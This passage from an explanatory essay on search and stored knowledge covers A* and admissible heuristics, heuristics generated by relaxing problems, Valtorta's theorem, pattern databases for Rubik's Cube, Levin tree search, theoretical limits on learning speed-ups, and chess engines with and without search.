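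As with Legg's number $h$, the extra length is information about how other programs behave, and no general procedure can fill in the tables. Blum's problems are also artificial, because he designed them to have this property. For checkable problems, when a solution exists, no program is faster than universal search by more than a constant factor, so such a large speed-up is impossible. A constant-factor speed-up remains possible, and Levin's open question about three-colouring concerns that case.

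### Fast algorithms that might be too long to find

Three-colouring is one of the NP-complete problems, into which every other checkable problem can be translated. Another is deciding whether a round trip through a given set of cities can be shorter than a given limit. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, and nobody has found one for any NP-complete problem. Abela, Cachia and Layfield (2025) suggest in *From P ≠ NP to Practice* that such algorithms might exist but be too long for people to discover.

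Abela and colleagues compare the shortest program that solves a problem in exponential time with the shortest one that solves it in polynomial time. The exponential-time program is always short, because it can list all candidate solutions and check each one, which takes little more code than the checker itself. A polynomial-time program for an NP-complete problem exists if and only if P = NP, and they suppose that even the shortest such program may be enormous. They extend the counting argument from strings to functions. There are $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions of an $n$-bit input, so almost all of them have no short program. They add that people tend to find short, modular procedures because working memory is limited.

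Taken literally, the claim that a powerful general method must be long fails because universal search is short. Suppose that P = NP and that some program of a million bits finds and checks solutions in $n^3$ steps, where $n$ is now the size of the input. Universal search then finds a solution, if there is one, in at most about $4 \cdot 2^{1{,}000{,}000} \cdot n^3$ steps, which is still polynomial in $n$.

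To handle inputs without a solution, the program answers "no" if the search has found nothing after $2^{2^{20}} \cdot n^3$ steps. This cut-off is always long enough because $2^{20}$ is about 1,049,000, which is more than the algorithm's million bits. The formula for the cut-off takes only a few dozen bits. So if there is a million-bit polynomial-time algorithm, there is also one not much longer than the universal searcher, at roughly a thousand bits plus the checker.

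The short algorithm is useless in practice, because $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ has more than 300,000 digits. The claim must therefore be about usable constants, for example that any program fast enough to handle a thousand cities must be very long. Universal search doesn't refute this version, but the counting argument gives it little support. Almost all functions lack short programs because they have no pattern, whereas an NP-complete problem can be defined in a few lines. Abela and colleagues accept that counting proves nothing about specific problems, and they call their hypothesis heuristic. Decades of failure to find a fast algorithm fit their view, but they fit equally well with the view that none exists.

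Abela and colleagues recommend that machines search among long programs, and that people trust the results only when they come with evidence that a computer can check. One test they propose, but do not carry out, concerns satisfiability, the problem of whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Solvers need a policy for choosing which variable to try next. The test would compare policies of size 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to see whether the larger ones solve more formulas or produce shorter proofs that a formula has no solution. If larger policies kept doing better, and nobody could compress them without losing the advantage, that would be some evidence that solving realistic formulas quickly requires a long policy.

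## How short is heuristic search, and can its heuristics be produced by a general rule?

Universal search is short and slow because it contains no knowledge of the problem. Heuristic search adds a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal. The best-known version, A*, takes about twenty lines of code. The estimate often takes only a line or two more, but a good estimate for a sliding-tile puzzle is useless for a road map. If somebody has to invent a new estimate for every problem, a general method has to contain all of them, which makes it long.

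One rule can produce many of these estimates. It deletes some of the problem's constraints and measures the distance to the goal in the easier problem that remains. Programs have used the rule to rediscover well-known heuristics and find new ones. But the rule saves work only when the easier problem can be solved quickly, and people have mostly had to supply the tricks for recognising when it can.

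### The A* loop

A* looks for the cheapest path from a starting state to a goal. A state might be an arrangement of a puzzle or a place on a map, and each move between states has a cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced the algorithm in 1968. For each state $n$ that it reaches, A* records $g(n)$, the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$, an estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. It ranks states by the sum:

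$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

The search then works as follows:

1. Put the starting state in a priority queue, a list sorted by $f$.
2. Take out the state with the lowest $f$. If it is a goal, stop.
3. Otherwise expand it, which means generating every state one move away and working out $g$ and $h$ for each.
4. Add these states to the queue, except any that the search has already reached at the same cost or less. Return to step 2.

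An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. With an admissible estimate, the first path that A* returns has the lowest possible cost. To see why, call this lowest cost $C^*$, and suppose A* is about to stop at a goal it reached by a costlier path. Some state on a lowest-cost path must still be in the queue with its correct $g$. Since $h$ is at most the remaining cost from that state, the state's $f$ is at most $C^*$. It therefore leaves the queue before the costlier goal does, so A* can't stop at that goal. The argument fails if estimates can be too high, because an overestimate may keep a state on the best path in the queue while A* finishes along a worse one.

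An estimate of zero everywhere is admissible, and it turns A* into Dijkstra's algorithm, a blind search that expands states in order of their distance from the start. Higher admissible estimates save work because A* has to expand the states whose $f$ is below $C^*$, and higher estimates leave fewer of them.

### A puzzle worked by hand

The eight-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and a blank square on a three-by-three board. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank.

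```
Start      Goal
1 2 3      1 2 3
4 _ 8      4 5 6
7 6 5      7 8 _
```

One standard estimate counts the misplaced tiles. Here those are the 5, the 6 and the 8, so the estimate is three. Another, Manhattan distance, adds up how many squares each tile is from its home, counting horizontally and vertically. Each of the three tiles is two squares away, so this estimate is six. The shortest solution also takes six moves.

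With Manhattan distance, the start has an $f$ of 0 + 6 = 6. Sliding the 6 or the 8 into the centre brings that tile one square closer to its goal position, so the new state has an $f$ of 1 + 5 = 6. Sliding the 2 or the 4 moves a correctly placed tile away, which gives 1 + 7 = 8, and A* never expands those states. If it breaks ties in favour of the longer path, it reaches the goal after expanding six states, all on the solution path.

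The count of misplaced tiles is less informative. Sliding the 6 or the 8 leaves three tiles out of place and gives an $f$ of 4, while sliding the 2 or the 4 gives an $f$ of 5. Since $f$ is below six for all four states, A* has to expand them all, and it expands a total of ten states. Blind search has to expand all 69 states that are fewer than six moves from the start.

The gap widens on harder puzzles. In published averages for random eight-puzzles with 12-move solutions, A* generates 227 states using the misplaced-tiles heuristic and 73 using Manhattan distance. For 24-move solutions, the averages are 39,135 and 1,641.

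### Deleting conditions from the move rule

Both tile estimates follow from the rules of the puzzle. Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992), in *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, reproduce a formal version of the move rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A tile may move from square $y$ to square $z$ if the tile is on $y$, $z$ is clear, and $y$ and $z$ are adjacent. Deleting conditions from this rule gives easier puzzles, and the length of the shortest solution to an easier puzzle serves as an estimate for the real one:

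| Condition deleted | What a tile may do | Estimate for the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slide into an adjacent blank | 6 (the true distance) |
| $z$ is clear | Slide to any adjacent square, even an occupied one | 6 (Manhattan distance) |
| $y$ and $z$ are adjacent | Jump into the blank from anywhere | 4 |
| Both | Jump to any square | 3 (misplaced tiles) |

An estimate of this kind is always admissible. Every legal move in the real puzzle is still legal in the relaxed one, so every real solution is also a relaxed solution, and the shortest relaxed solution can't be longer than the shortest real one.

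Several researchers had the idea independently in the 1970s and early 1980s. Pearl, in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, suggested that people discover heuristics by consulting simplified models of a problem. He also outlined a mechanical procedure that refines and deletes constraints until it reaches a problem that splits into more or less separate parts. His 1984 book *Heuristics* made the approach widely known. Hansson, Mayer and Yung reduce it to three steps: simplify the problem, solve the simplified version, and use the length of the solution as the estimate.

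### A program that finds its own heuristics

Pearl's procedure was only a proposal. *Discovering Admissible Heuristics by Abstracting and Optimizing* (Mostow and Prieditis, 1989) presented a working program, ABSOLVER, apparently the first to generate heuristics that guarantee optimal paths. It tried every simplification in its repertoire, which took too long on most problems. *Machine Discovery of Effective Admissible Heuristics* (Prieditis, 1993) described a second version that looked only for simplifications likely to make a problem quick to solve.

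Absolver II has a catalogue of seven ways to simplify a problem and another of six ways to speed up solving the simplified version. For the eight-puzzle, it detects that the tiles interfere with one another only through the blank. It deletes every mention of the blank, which lets it split the puzzle into eight independent problems, one per tile. The split reduces the number of positions to search from $9^8$, or about 43 million, since tiles may now share squares, to nine for each of the eight problems, or 72 in total. The sum of the eight solution lengths is the Manhattan distance.

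Prieditis counts 4,096 ($2^{12}$) ways to simplify the eight-puzzle by dropping conditions from the move rule or facts from the goal. Given the rules and the catalogues of possible simplifications, twelve bits are therefore enough to specify the one that gives Manhattan distance. Manhattan distance adds very little to the length of the general method, even though it looks like specialised knowledge about tiles.

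Prieditis tested the program on 13 problems and reports effective heuristics for six. The best result was for Rubik's Cube, where the program added the number of moves needed to place the centre pieces to the number needed to place the corners. Prieditis calls this the first known non-trivial admissible heuristic for the cube, and estimates that search using it finds long solutions about eight orders of magnitude faster than breadth-first search. In a problem about pushing boxes between rooms, the search expanded 267 times fewer states. For Instant Insanity, a puzzle with coloured cubes, the gain was only a factor of 2.6, even though Prieditis defines "effective" as a speedup of roughly ten times or more.

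The failures had two main causes. For the eight-queens puzzle and for scheduling jobs on one machine, every simplification that the program could solve quickly had lost too much of the original problem. The travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, has a good relaxation, which asks only for the shortest network of roads connecting the unvisited cities. But the program had no method for solving that relaxation quickly. Mathematicians took about forty years from the first discussions of the problem to find the estimate this gives, and Prieditis derived it by hand with his method. So the rule covers more cases than the program did, but each new kind of quick solution has to be added to the catalogue.

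People also decided how to describe each problem to the program. One description of the eight-puzzle led to Manhattan distance. Another, which recorded rows and columns separately, led to a more accurate estimate that Prieditis calls X-Y. The results on 13 problems therefore show that a short catalogue can produce good heuristics from descriptions that a skilled person has prepared. This is a weaker result than showing that it can do so from any correct description.

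### Ignoring what actions undo

Absolver II chose a different simplification for each problem. Automated planners need a more uniform method, because they must produce a plan for any task they are given in a formal description. In the most common kind of description, a state is a list of facts, and each action has three lists: the facts it requires, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Sliding a tile adds the fact that the tile is on its new square and deletes the fact that it is on its old one.

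The delete relaxation ignores every action's delete list, so facts that become true stay true. A tile that has moved is on both its old and new squares, and a shopper still has the money after spending it. The same simplification applies to every task in the language, so nobody has to choose what to drop.

The planner first gives every fact that is already true a cost of zero. For any other fact, it finds the action that adds the fact and whose requirements have the lowest cost, then adds one to that cost. It repeats the calculation until the costs stop changing, and then combines the costs of the goals, either by adding them or by taking the largest. Suppose a robot has to buy ten items at one shop. The real plan has 11 actions, one drive and ten purchases. Each item has a cost of two, for the drive and the purchase. Adding the ten costs gives 20, because the sum counts the drive ten times,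 while taking the largest gives two, because it leaves out nine of the purchases. Only the largest cost is guaranteed to be admissible. *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning*, by Haslum, Bonet and Geffner, describes what it leaves out as a serious limitation, since such estimates capture only the highest-cost chain of actions in the relaxed problem.

Planners that don't guarantee the shortest plan can use the higher figures. The HSP planner used the sum and was competitive with the leading planners of other kinds in the 1998 international planning competition. A later planner, FF, builds a plan for the relaxed task and counts its actions, which gives the correct answer of 11 in the shopping example. FF was the most successful automatic planner in the 2000 competition. These results are better evidence for a general rule than ABSOLVER's, because the planners applied one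 fixed simplification to tasks that other people had written. Researchers spent years refining such estimates by hand, and language models now write some of them as code.

The delete relaxation gives poor estimates when progress requires undoing earlier progress. In the Towers of Hanoi with ten disks, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves because the small disks repeatedly have to move out of the way. If deletions are ignored, each disk moves only once, so the estimate is about ten. The only heuristic Absolver II found for this puzzle, the number of misplaced disks, is no better. These relaxations don't lead to the short general solution that Schmidhuber's system found.

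### Valtorta's theorem

Computing the estimate takes time. Valtorta (1983), in *A Result on the Computational Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, analyzed the most automatic version of the method. It runs A* on the original problem and computes each estimate by a blind search of a relaxed problem, made by deleting conditions so that more moves are legal. He proved that this never expands fewer states in total than a blind search of the original problem.

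The proof takes any state $s$ that blind search would have to expand, which means that $s$ is closer to the start than the goal is. There are three possibilities:

- A* expands $s$ in the original problem, and nothing is saved.
- A* puts $s$ in its queue but never expands it. It needed an estimate for $s$, so it ran a search of the relaxed problem that began at $s$, and the first step of that search was to expand $s$.
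- A* never reaches $s$, because it left some earlier state $m$, on a shortest path to $s$, unexpanded in the queue. It did so because the estimate for $m$ was high, which means that the goal is far from $m$ in the relaxed problem.

The last case needs a short calculation. Write $d(a,b)$ for the distance from $a$ to $b$ in the original problem. Since blind search would expand $s$, we have $d(\text{start},m) + d(m,s) < C^*$. Since A* left $m$ unexpanded, we also have $d(\text{start},m) + h(m) \ge C^*$. Together these give

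$$d(m,s) < h(m)$$

The relaxed problem has all the original moves and more, so $s$ is at least as close to $m$ there as in the original. The relaxed search from $m$ had to cover a distance of $h(m)$ before it reached the goal, so it expanded $s$ on the way.

The loss can be very large. In the worked puzzle, blind search expands 69 states. If we relax the puzzle by letting tiles share squares and ignoring the blank, then search it blindly as a single problem, we expand 32,160 arrangements just to get the first estimate. Adding the eight tile distances gives the same estimate, six, almost immediately.

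It also doesn't help to use a very simple relaxed problem to guide the search of a moderately simple one, and that in turn to guide the search of the original. Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta proved that applying the simplest problem's estimate directly to the original is at least as efficient, apart from the handling of ties. They conclude that a relaxed problem is useful only if it comes with an efficient way to solve it.

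Valtorta acknowledged that his measure counts expanding a state in the relaxed problem the same as expanding one in the original. If a relaxed state takes a hundredth of the time to process, a method can expand more states in total and still be faster. His theorem also covers only estimates computed by blind search in problems relaxed by adding moves, so it doesn't rule out gains from other kinds of relaxation or other ways of computing the estimates.

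### Ways around the theorem

Manhattan distance avoids this problem because it can be computed without searching the whole relaxed puzzle. Splitting a problem into independent parts often makes such a search unnecessary, but not always. The X-Y estimate splits the puzzle into one part for the rows and one for the columns, and nobody knew how to solve either part without search. Hansson and colleagues cite Mostow and Prieditis's finding that computing X-Y during the search was about six times slower than using Manhattan distance alone.

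Another way around this is to merge states. If many states of the original problem correspond to one state of a simpler problem, expanding that one state can replace expanding all of them. Holte, Perez and colleagues give an example in *Hierarchical A\**, using a square grid where the task is to travel along the bottom row from one corner to the other. On a 100 by 100 grid, blind search expands 4,950 squares. If we treat each column as one state, a search across the columns expands 99 of them and gives the exact distance to the goal column from every square. A* then expands only the 99 squares on the path before the goal, for a total of 198 expansions.

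Holte and colleagues also tested this on eight search problems, using 200 pairs of start and goal states for each. Their program grouped each state with its neighbours, then grouped the groups in the same way until only one group remained. The first version expanded more states than blind search on all eight problems, and over 17 times as many on the Towers of Hanoi. It searched the same abstract states again for every estimate, even though the goal had not changed. When the program stored distances and paths from earlier searches, it beat blind search on five of the problems. With larger groups, using the best size for each problem, it beat blind search on all eight.

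The savings ranged from about 1 per cent to 32 per cent of the expansions. The program still took more computing time than blind search on five of the eight problems, though Holte and colleagues call their implementation clumsy. The experiment shows that automatic estimates can get past Valtorta's limit without human insight into the problem, but the gains are far smaller than those from a good tile heuristic.

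Valtorta counts the work of computing estimates separately for each problem, so the remaining way to save work is to reuse them. A program that has to solve many puzzles with the same goal can compute the relaxed distances once and look them up afterwards. Prieditis did this for X-Y, which had been six times slower than Manhattan distance. With its values in a table, X-Y became the best admissible estimate he tested for the eight-puzzle, and it expanded 1.8 times fewer states than Linear Conflict, an improved version of Manhattan distance. Pattern databases store such distances on a much larger scale, and they also gain speed by making the description longer.

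### Do heuristics depend on the goal?

A stored table of distances to one goal is no use for another. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that good heuristics usually don't have this problem, because they depend heavily on the environment but little on the goal. If that is right, an agent that stays in one environment can learn a modest set of heuristics and use them for almost any task there.

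His main example is a maze. If we ignore the walls, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length is an admissible estimate for any pair of start and end points. A heuristic can also be specific to one maze and still help with many trips through it. If a maze has two equal halves joined by one door, "go to the door first" helps with every trip that crosses from one half to the other, which is about half of all trips between random points.

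Wentworth's explanation is that an environment has stable constraints, such as the laws of physics or a person's available time and money. The same few constraints tend to be the limiting ones for many goals, so relaxing the others gives similar heuristics each time. For example, someone with a full calendar can sensibly plan a shopping trip, a meeting or a holiday by first finding a free slot. Wentworth accepts that straight-line distance is a terrible guide in some environments. Two points on either side of a wall can be a hundred steps apart if the corridor between them doubles back.

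The eight-puzzle supports the claim as long as every goal is a complete arrangement of the tiles. The formula for Manhattan distance stays the same, and only the home squares change. But suppose the goal is only to have tile 1 in the top-left corner. In the worked position tile 1 is already there, so the true distance is zero. The formula still gives six, so it is no longer admissible. Applying relaxation to the new goal gives a correct estimate that counts only tile 1, so the rule that generates heuristics carries over here even though the heuristic it generated earlier does not.

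Road maps have the same limitation. Straight-line distance works as a heuristic for driving between any two cities. For a tour of twenty cities that ends where it began, the distance back to the starting point is almost useless for estimating the length of the trip, and the network-of-roads estimate is much better. The roads are the same in both tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the goal. Wentworth's claim therefore seems right for goals of one kind, such as reaching a place, and much weaker for goals that differ in kind. He gives examples and an explanation but doesn't measure how often real tasks share their limiting constraints.

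Absolver II used the goal to choose its simplifications, whereas Holte and colleagues grouped states without using it. Both approaches were tested on Fool's Disk, a puzzle with four concentric rings of numbers that the player rotates until each of the eight spokes adds up to 12. Absolver II added opposite spokes together, so that each diameter had to reach 24, and discarded any state from which that was impossible. This reduced the number of states expanded by a factor of 45 compared with exhaustive search. The groups that ignored the goal reduced the number by a factor of only 1.4, from 1,635 to 1,172. The comparison is rough because the two programs used different moves and search methods, and Holte and colleagues averaged over random goals. Still, much of the larger gain plausibly came from using the goal. Wentworth also argues that training tends to produce general-purpose search in neural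 networks, but that depends on how training selects among procedures as well as on whether such heuristics exist.

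## How much search does stored knowledge save?

A program that stores more can search less, but the amount of search each stored bit saves varies enormously. In universal search, shortening the solver by one bit halves the running time. In the best-known work on Rubik's Cube, halving the search meant doubling a table that already held hundreds of millions of bits. A table has to be useful for every position that might come up, and any one search uses only a small part of it.

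### Tables of solved subproblems

A pattern database stores exact solution lengths for a simplified version of a problem, such as Rubik's Cube with some of the pieces ignored. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) used this method to solve randomly scrambled cubes in the fewest possible moves, which Korf believed had not been done before. The whole cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ reachable positions, but its eight corner pieces have only 88,179,840 arrangements. Korf's program worked outwards from the solved cube, recording every corner arrangement one move away, then two, and so on. No arrangement needs more than 11 moves, so each entry fits in four bits and the table takes 42 megabytes.

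Two smaller tables each cover six of the twelve edge pieces. For each position in the search, the program looks up all three distances and uses the largest as its estimate. Adding them could overestimate the true distance, because a single twist moves corners and edges together. The three tables occupy 82 megabytes, or about 690 million bits, and took about an hour to build. The search algorithm is IDA*, a version of A* that avoids storing A*'s queue by running a series of depth-first searches with a rising limit on $f$.

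Korf had first tried a three-dimensional Manhattan distance, which gives an average estimate of 5.5 moves. With that estimate, a search to a depth of 18 moves would have taken over 250 years. The tables raised the average estimate to 8.9 moves and cut the time to less than four weeks. He solved ten random cubes, six of which needed 18 moves, and the hardest required searching about a trillion positions. The tables took an hour to build and saved many times that on the first cube.

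Korf also proposed a rule for how much a table saves. Suppose that each position leads to $b$ new ones, so that about $b^d$ positions lie within $d$ moves. A space of $n$ positions then has typical solutions of about $\log_b n$ moves, and a table with $m$ entries gives an average estimate of about $\log_b m$. If an estimate of $e$ moves removes $e$ levels from the search, the number of positions generated is

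$$t \approx b^{\,\log_b n - \log_b m} = \frac{n}{m}$$

Doubling the memory therefore halves the search. The derivation is rough, but two of its errors partly cancel. It understates the average estimate in the table, and it ignores that most of the positions a search visits have low estimates. For Korf's table of 173 million entries, the rule predicts a search of 250 billion positions. Solving his ten cubes took an average of 353 billion positions per cube, about 1.4 times the prediction.

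In *Engineering Optimal Solvers for Rubik's Cubes*, Grumser (2022) tested the rule with a table of all the edge arrangements, which has 981 billion entries and fills about a terabyte. Over 5,000 random cubes, the search generated 150 million positions on average, 3.4 times as many as the rule predicts. Grumser used about 5,700 times as many entries as Korf, which reduced the search by a factor of about 2,400. The rule still holds roughly at this scale, although the search shrank somewhat less than in proportion to the added memory.

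By the same rule, Korf's tables halve the search about 27 times compared with searching the whole space, and each further halving requires doubling the number of entries. Some of the tables' memory is wasted because neighbouring positions have similar distances. In *Compressing Pattern Databases*, Felner, Meshulam and colleagues used this similarity to compress tables for sliding-tile puzzles and a four-peg version of the Towers of Hanoi. The compressed tables cut search time by up to a factor of 1,000 for the same amount of memory.

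Like the tic-tac-toe table, these tables have a short description, so a user who can wait an hour before solving the first cube needs only the program that builds them. Korf also tried an algorithm by Amos Fiat and colleagues that needs no pattern database. It searches forwards from the scrambled cube and backwards from the solved one, and builds long move sequences by combining short ones. It stores only positions within about a quarter of the solution length from either end. Korf's version replaced most of the stored data with a better search method, and on searches to 18 moves it ran about half as fast as the program with 82 megabytes of tables.

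### Searching with a learned policy

A pattern database estimates the distance to the goal. Trained networks often supply a policy instead, which gives each possible next move a probability. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, worked out how much search a policy saves. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, multiplies the probabilities of the moves on the path to a position $n$ to get $\pi(n)$. It always expands the position with the lowest $d(n)/\pi(n)$, where $d(n)$ is the number of moves so far. The number of positions it expands before it reaches a solution $n^*$ is at most

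$$N \le 1 + \frac{d(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}$$

To see why, let $c$ be the cost of the first solution. Every path explored by then has cost at most $c$, so its length is at most $c$ times its probability. The probabilities of the paths to the endpoints of the explored tree add up to at most one, so their lengths add up to at most $c$. Every explored position lies on one of these paths, so there are at most $c$ positions besides the starting one.

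Ranking positions by probability alone would not be enough. Suppose half the probability leads into an endless corridor with no choices. Every position in the corridor then has a probability of one half, and a search that always took the most probable position would never leave it.

In an invented puzzle with four possible moves at each step and a single ten-move solution, the bound works out as follows:

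| Policy | Probability of the solution | Most positions expanded |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for every move | about 1 in 1,050,000 | 10.5 million |
| 80% for every correct move | 10.7% | 94 |
| 80% for nine correct moves, 1% for the tenth | 0.13% | about 7,450 |

If we count a probability of $2^{-k}$ as $k$ bits, the three probabilities correspond to 20 bits, 3.2 bits and 9.5 bits. A policy that saves one bit halves the bound, just as a solver one bit shorter does in universal search. In this example, one badly misjudged move makes the search 80 times longer, so a policy has to judge every move along the path reasonably well.

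Orseau and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. With equal probabilities for all moves and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, it solved 88. With move probabilities from a trained network, it solved all 1,000 in a total of 6.6 million expansions. During training, the network's moves alone had solved only about 65 per cent of levels, so the search corrected many of the network's mistakes.

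That training took 3.5 billion steps. A blind search that didn't recognise repeated positions would need about as many to reach a depth of 16 on a single level, and solutions are usually more than 30 moves long. But in this test, the trained network's weights saved about as much search as a heuristic that takes a few lines to state. The planner LAMA, which used the delete-relaxation heuristic from FF and no training, solved every level in a total of 3.2 million expansions. Levin tree search needed slightly fewer expansions than LAMA on 998 of the levels combined, but it used more than half of its total on the last two.

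### Starting again from a promising position

A long solution has a low probability even under a good policy, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, reduce the search needed by dividing the problem into parts. Their example is a tree with two branches at every step and one solution at depth 100. The solution lies below one of 1,000 marked positions at depth 50. A search that ignores the marks may need around $2^{100}$ visits, or about $10^{30}$. One that first finds all the marked positions and then searches below each needs about $1{,}001 \times 2^{51}$, or $2 \times 10^{18}$.

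The algorithm from Orseau and colleagues in effect starts a new Levin tree search at every position it visits. A second guide, the rerooter, sets each search's share of the time. If ordinary Levin tree search takes time $T$ and the solution divides perfectly into $q$ parts, this algorithm takes time proportional to $q \cdot T^{1/q}$. With four parts, a trillion steps become a few thousand, up to a constant factor. False clues can still add a lot of search time, and Orseau and colleagues prove that no search can avoid this in general.

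The guarantee assumes that somebody supplies the rerooter. The 2024 paper leaves learning one to later work, and *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) examines where a rerooter's information could come from. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the original algorithm to language models. Each "thought", a reasoning step written by the model, counts as a move, and the model's probabilities serve as the policy. The bound holds for any tree, so it also limits how many thoughts the search has to expand.

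### How much past data can help

Levin tree search takes the policy as given. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, ask how much a solver can gain by learning from earlier problems, when a test can check each proposed solution. They measure the time to find a solution $h$ as its number of steps $T(h)$ divided by its probability, as in Levin tree search. If the solver's model gives $h$ a probability of $2^{-\ell(h)}$, this time is $2^{\ell(h)} \cdot T(h)$. After the model has learned from data $D$, the exponent falls to $\ell(h|D)$, so

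$$\log_2 \text{speed-up} = \ell(h) - \ell(h|D)$$

The right-hand side is the information the data and the solution share under this model's encoding. For an ideal compressor it becomes $K(h) - K(h|D)$, which Achille and Soatto use to measure the best possible speed-up.

The same arithmetic applies to programs. In the earlier example, universal search needed about 35 years for a 40-bit solver that runs for a million steps. Suppose the solver uses subroutines from earlier problems, and giving those subroutines short names cuts its description to 15 bits. The search then takes $2^{15} \times 10^6$ steps, or about 33 seconds on the same machine. The search is 34 million times faster, although the solver itself still runs for a million steps. A hint in a language model's prompt works the same way, and ten relevant bits can make the search about 1,000 times faster.

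The 25 bits saved here are only the part of past experience that is relevant to this one problem. A full description of the method must also include the definitions of the subroutines, which may take thousands of bits. This is why Korf's tables look so large compared with the theorem's figure. They contain distances for millions of arrangements that a given search never visits.

The second theorem limits the speed-up by the complexity of the source, the process $q$ that generates the problems and their solutions:

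$$\log_2 \text{speed-up} \le K(q)$$

Past data and the new solution are separate samples from $q$, so the data can help only by providing information about $q$, which is at most $K(q)$ bits. One passage in the paper gives this as an equality, but the derivation supports only an upper limit. If a 25-bit program describes the source, learning can save at most the factor of 34 million in the example.

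Achille and Soatto conclude that learning saves the most time when the source of the problems is complex. An ideal searcher could describe a simple source in a few bits without seeing any data, so data would save it little time. In the extreme case, the solutions come from Solomonoff's prior, which has a very short definition, and past examples almost never share much information with the next solution. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of the common argument that learning works because the world is simple, so that a few mechanisms explain many problems.

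They think human writing is such a source. Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, says that the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text grows as a power of their length, with an exponent of about 0.8, and shows no sign of levelling off. One process that behaves like this draws on an endless supply of fixed facts, a few common and most rare. In that process, ten times as much text reveals only about six times as many different facts, and each further bit of memory stores a fact less likely to be useful.

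The theorem is weaker evidence against simple worlds than it first appears, because even a 100-bit source, which is shorter than Tromp's prime program, allows a speed-up by a factor of $10^{30}$. The limit matters in practice only if the source is extremely simple, or if each solution is so long that even this speed-up leaves too much to search.

The limit also ignores running time, because Kolmogorov complexity does. By that measure, Korf's tables contain almost no information beyond the rules of the cube, yet they cut the search from centuries to weeks. The first theorem can account for this saving, since it holds for the code lengths that a particular model assigns. The limit of $K(q)$ applies to an ideal compressor with unlimited time, but a real learner in a simple world can gain a great deal by storing results that are slow to recompute.

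A solver with unlimited time doesn't need to learn at all. In the 40-bit example, a user who can wait a year needs data that save about five bits, while a user who wants an answer in half a minute needs data that save 25 bits. Achille and Soatto infer that as computing budgets grow, a model could keep improving its scores by brute force while learning less, and they compare such a model to a savant. This prediction is theoretical. They suggest penalising running time in training to prevent that outcome.

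### Chess with and without search

Chess programs range from a few hundred bytes to hundreds of millions of trained weights. 1K ZX Chess, written in the early 1980s for a home computer with one kilobyte of memory, took 672 bytes. It played weakly and left out some of the rules. Sunfish, a more recent program by Thomas Ahle, is 131 lines of Python, excluding comments and blank lines. According to its documentation, it has a rating above 2000 on the website Lichess, the level of a strong club player. Apart from the rules and the search, it contains little more than a table of what each piece is worth on each square.

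Small engines depend on alpha-beta pruning, a form of minimax that abandons a line of play once it is clearly worse than one already examined. With 35 legal moves per position, a full search six moves deep (three by each side) has 1.8 billion final positions. If alpha-beta always tries the best move first, it examines only about 86,000 of them. A few lines of code can therefore reduce the number of final positions examined by a factor of up to 21,000, but getting close to this requires some knowledge of which moves are likely to be good.

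The strongest chess engines combine search with trained networks. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as the strongest engine of its time. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search and evaluates positions with a trained network tens of megabytes in size. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, uses a larger network and examines fewer positions.

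At the other end, Ruoss and colleagues (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) trained a 270-million-weight network to play chess without explicit search. The network learned to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations of every legal move in positions from ten million human games, 15 billion moves in all. It plays the move with the highest predicted evaluation. At 16 bits per weight, the network takes up about 4.3 billion bits.

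| Program | What it stores | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunfish | 131 lines of code | Alpha-beta | Above 2000 (Lichess) |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | 270 million weights | None | 2895 (Lichess blitz, 2024) |
| Leela Chess Zero | Large trained network | Monte Carlo tree search | 3444 (CCRL, April 2026) |
| Stockfish | Compact trained network | Alpha-beta | 3652 (CCRL, April 2026) |

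*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports the two CCRL figures, which come from slower games between engines. The Lichess ratings come from a different pool of players, and the 2895 comes from fast games against humans, so subtracting one entry in the column from another doesn't measure the value of search.

A comparison on chess puzzles comes closer. *Stop Regressing* (2024) trained a network of the same size on the same kind of Stockfish data, but represented the evaluations differently. On 10,000 puzzles, the network did about as well as a version of AlphaZero that simulated 400 lines of play per move. In that test, a larger store of trained weights made up for roughly 400 simulations per move. The two systems had different networks and training, so the figure is only a rough guide.

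Such networks can also learn without a stronger engine. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of Leela's own networks, which learned from self-play and reaches grandmaster level by policy alone. But search produced the knowledge in both networks. For the network of Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish used about 8,864 days of computing time on the training data, or around 1.5 seconds per position. That network therefore has to choose more than 500 million moves, about as many as there were positions in its training data, before it saves any computing time compared with running Stockfish.

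The network also doesn't fully replace the search it learned from. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) calls it a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish, but says a perfect copy is "still beyond reach". The rating of such a network doesn't show whether it has stored many separate patterns or learned to look ahead internally.

### The Bitter Lesson

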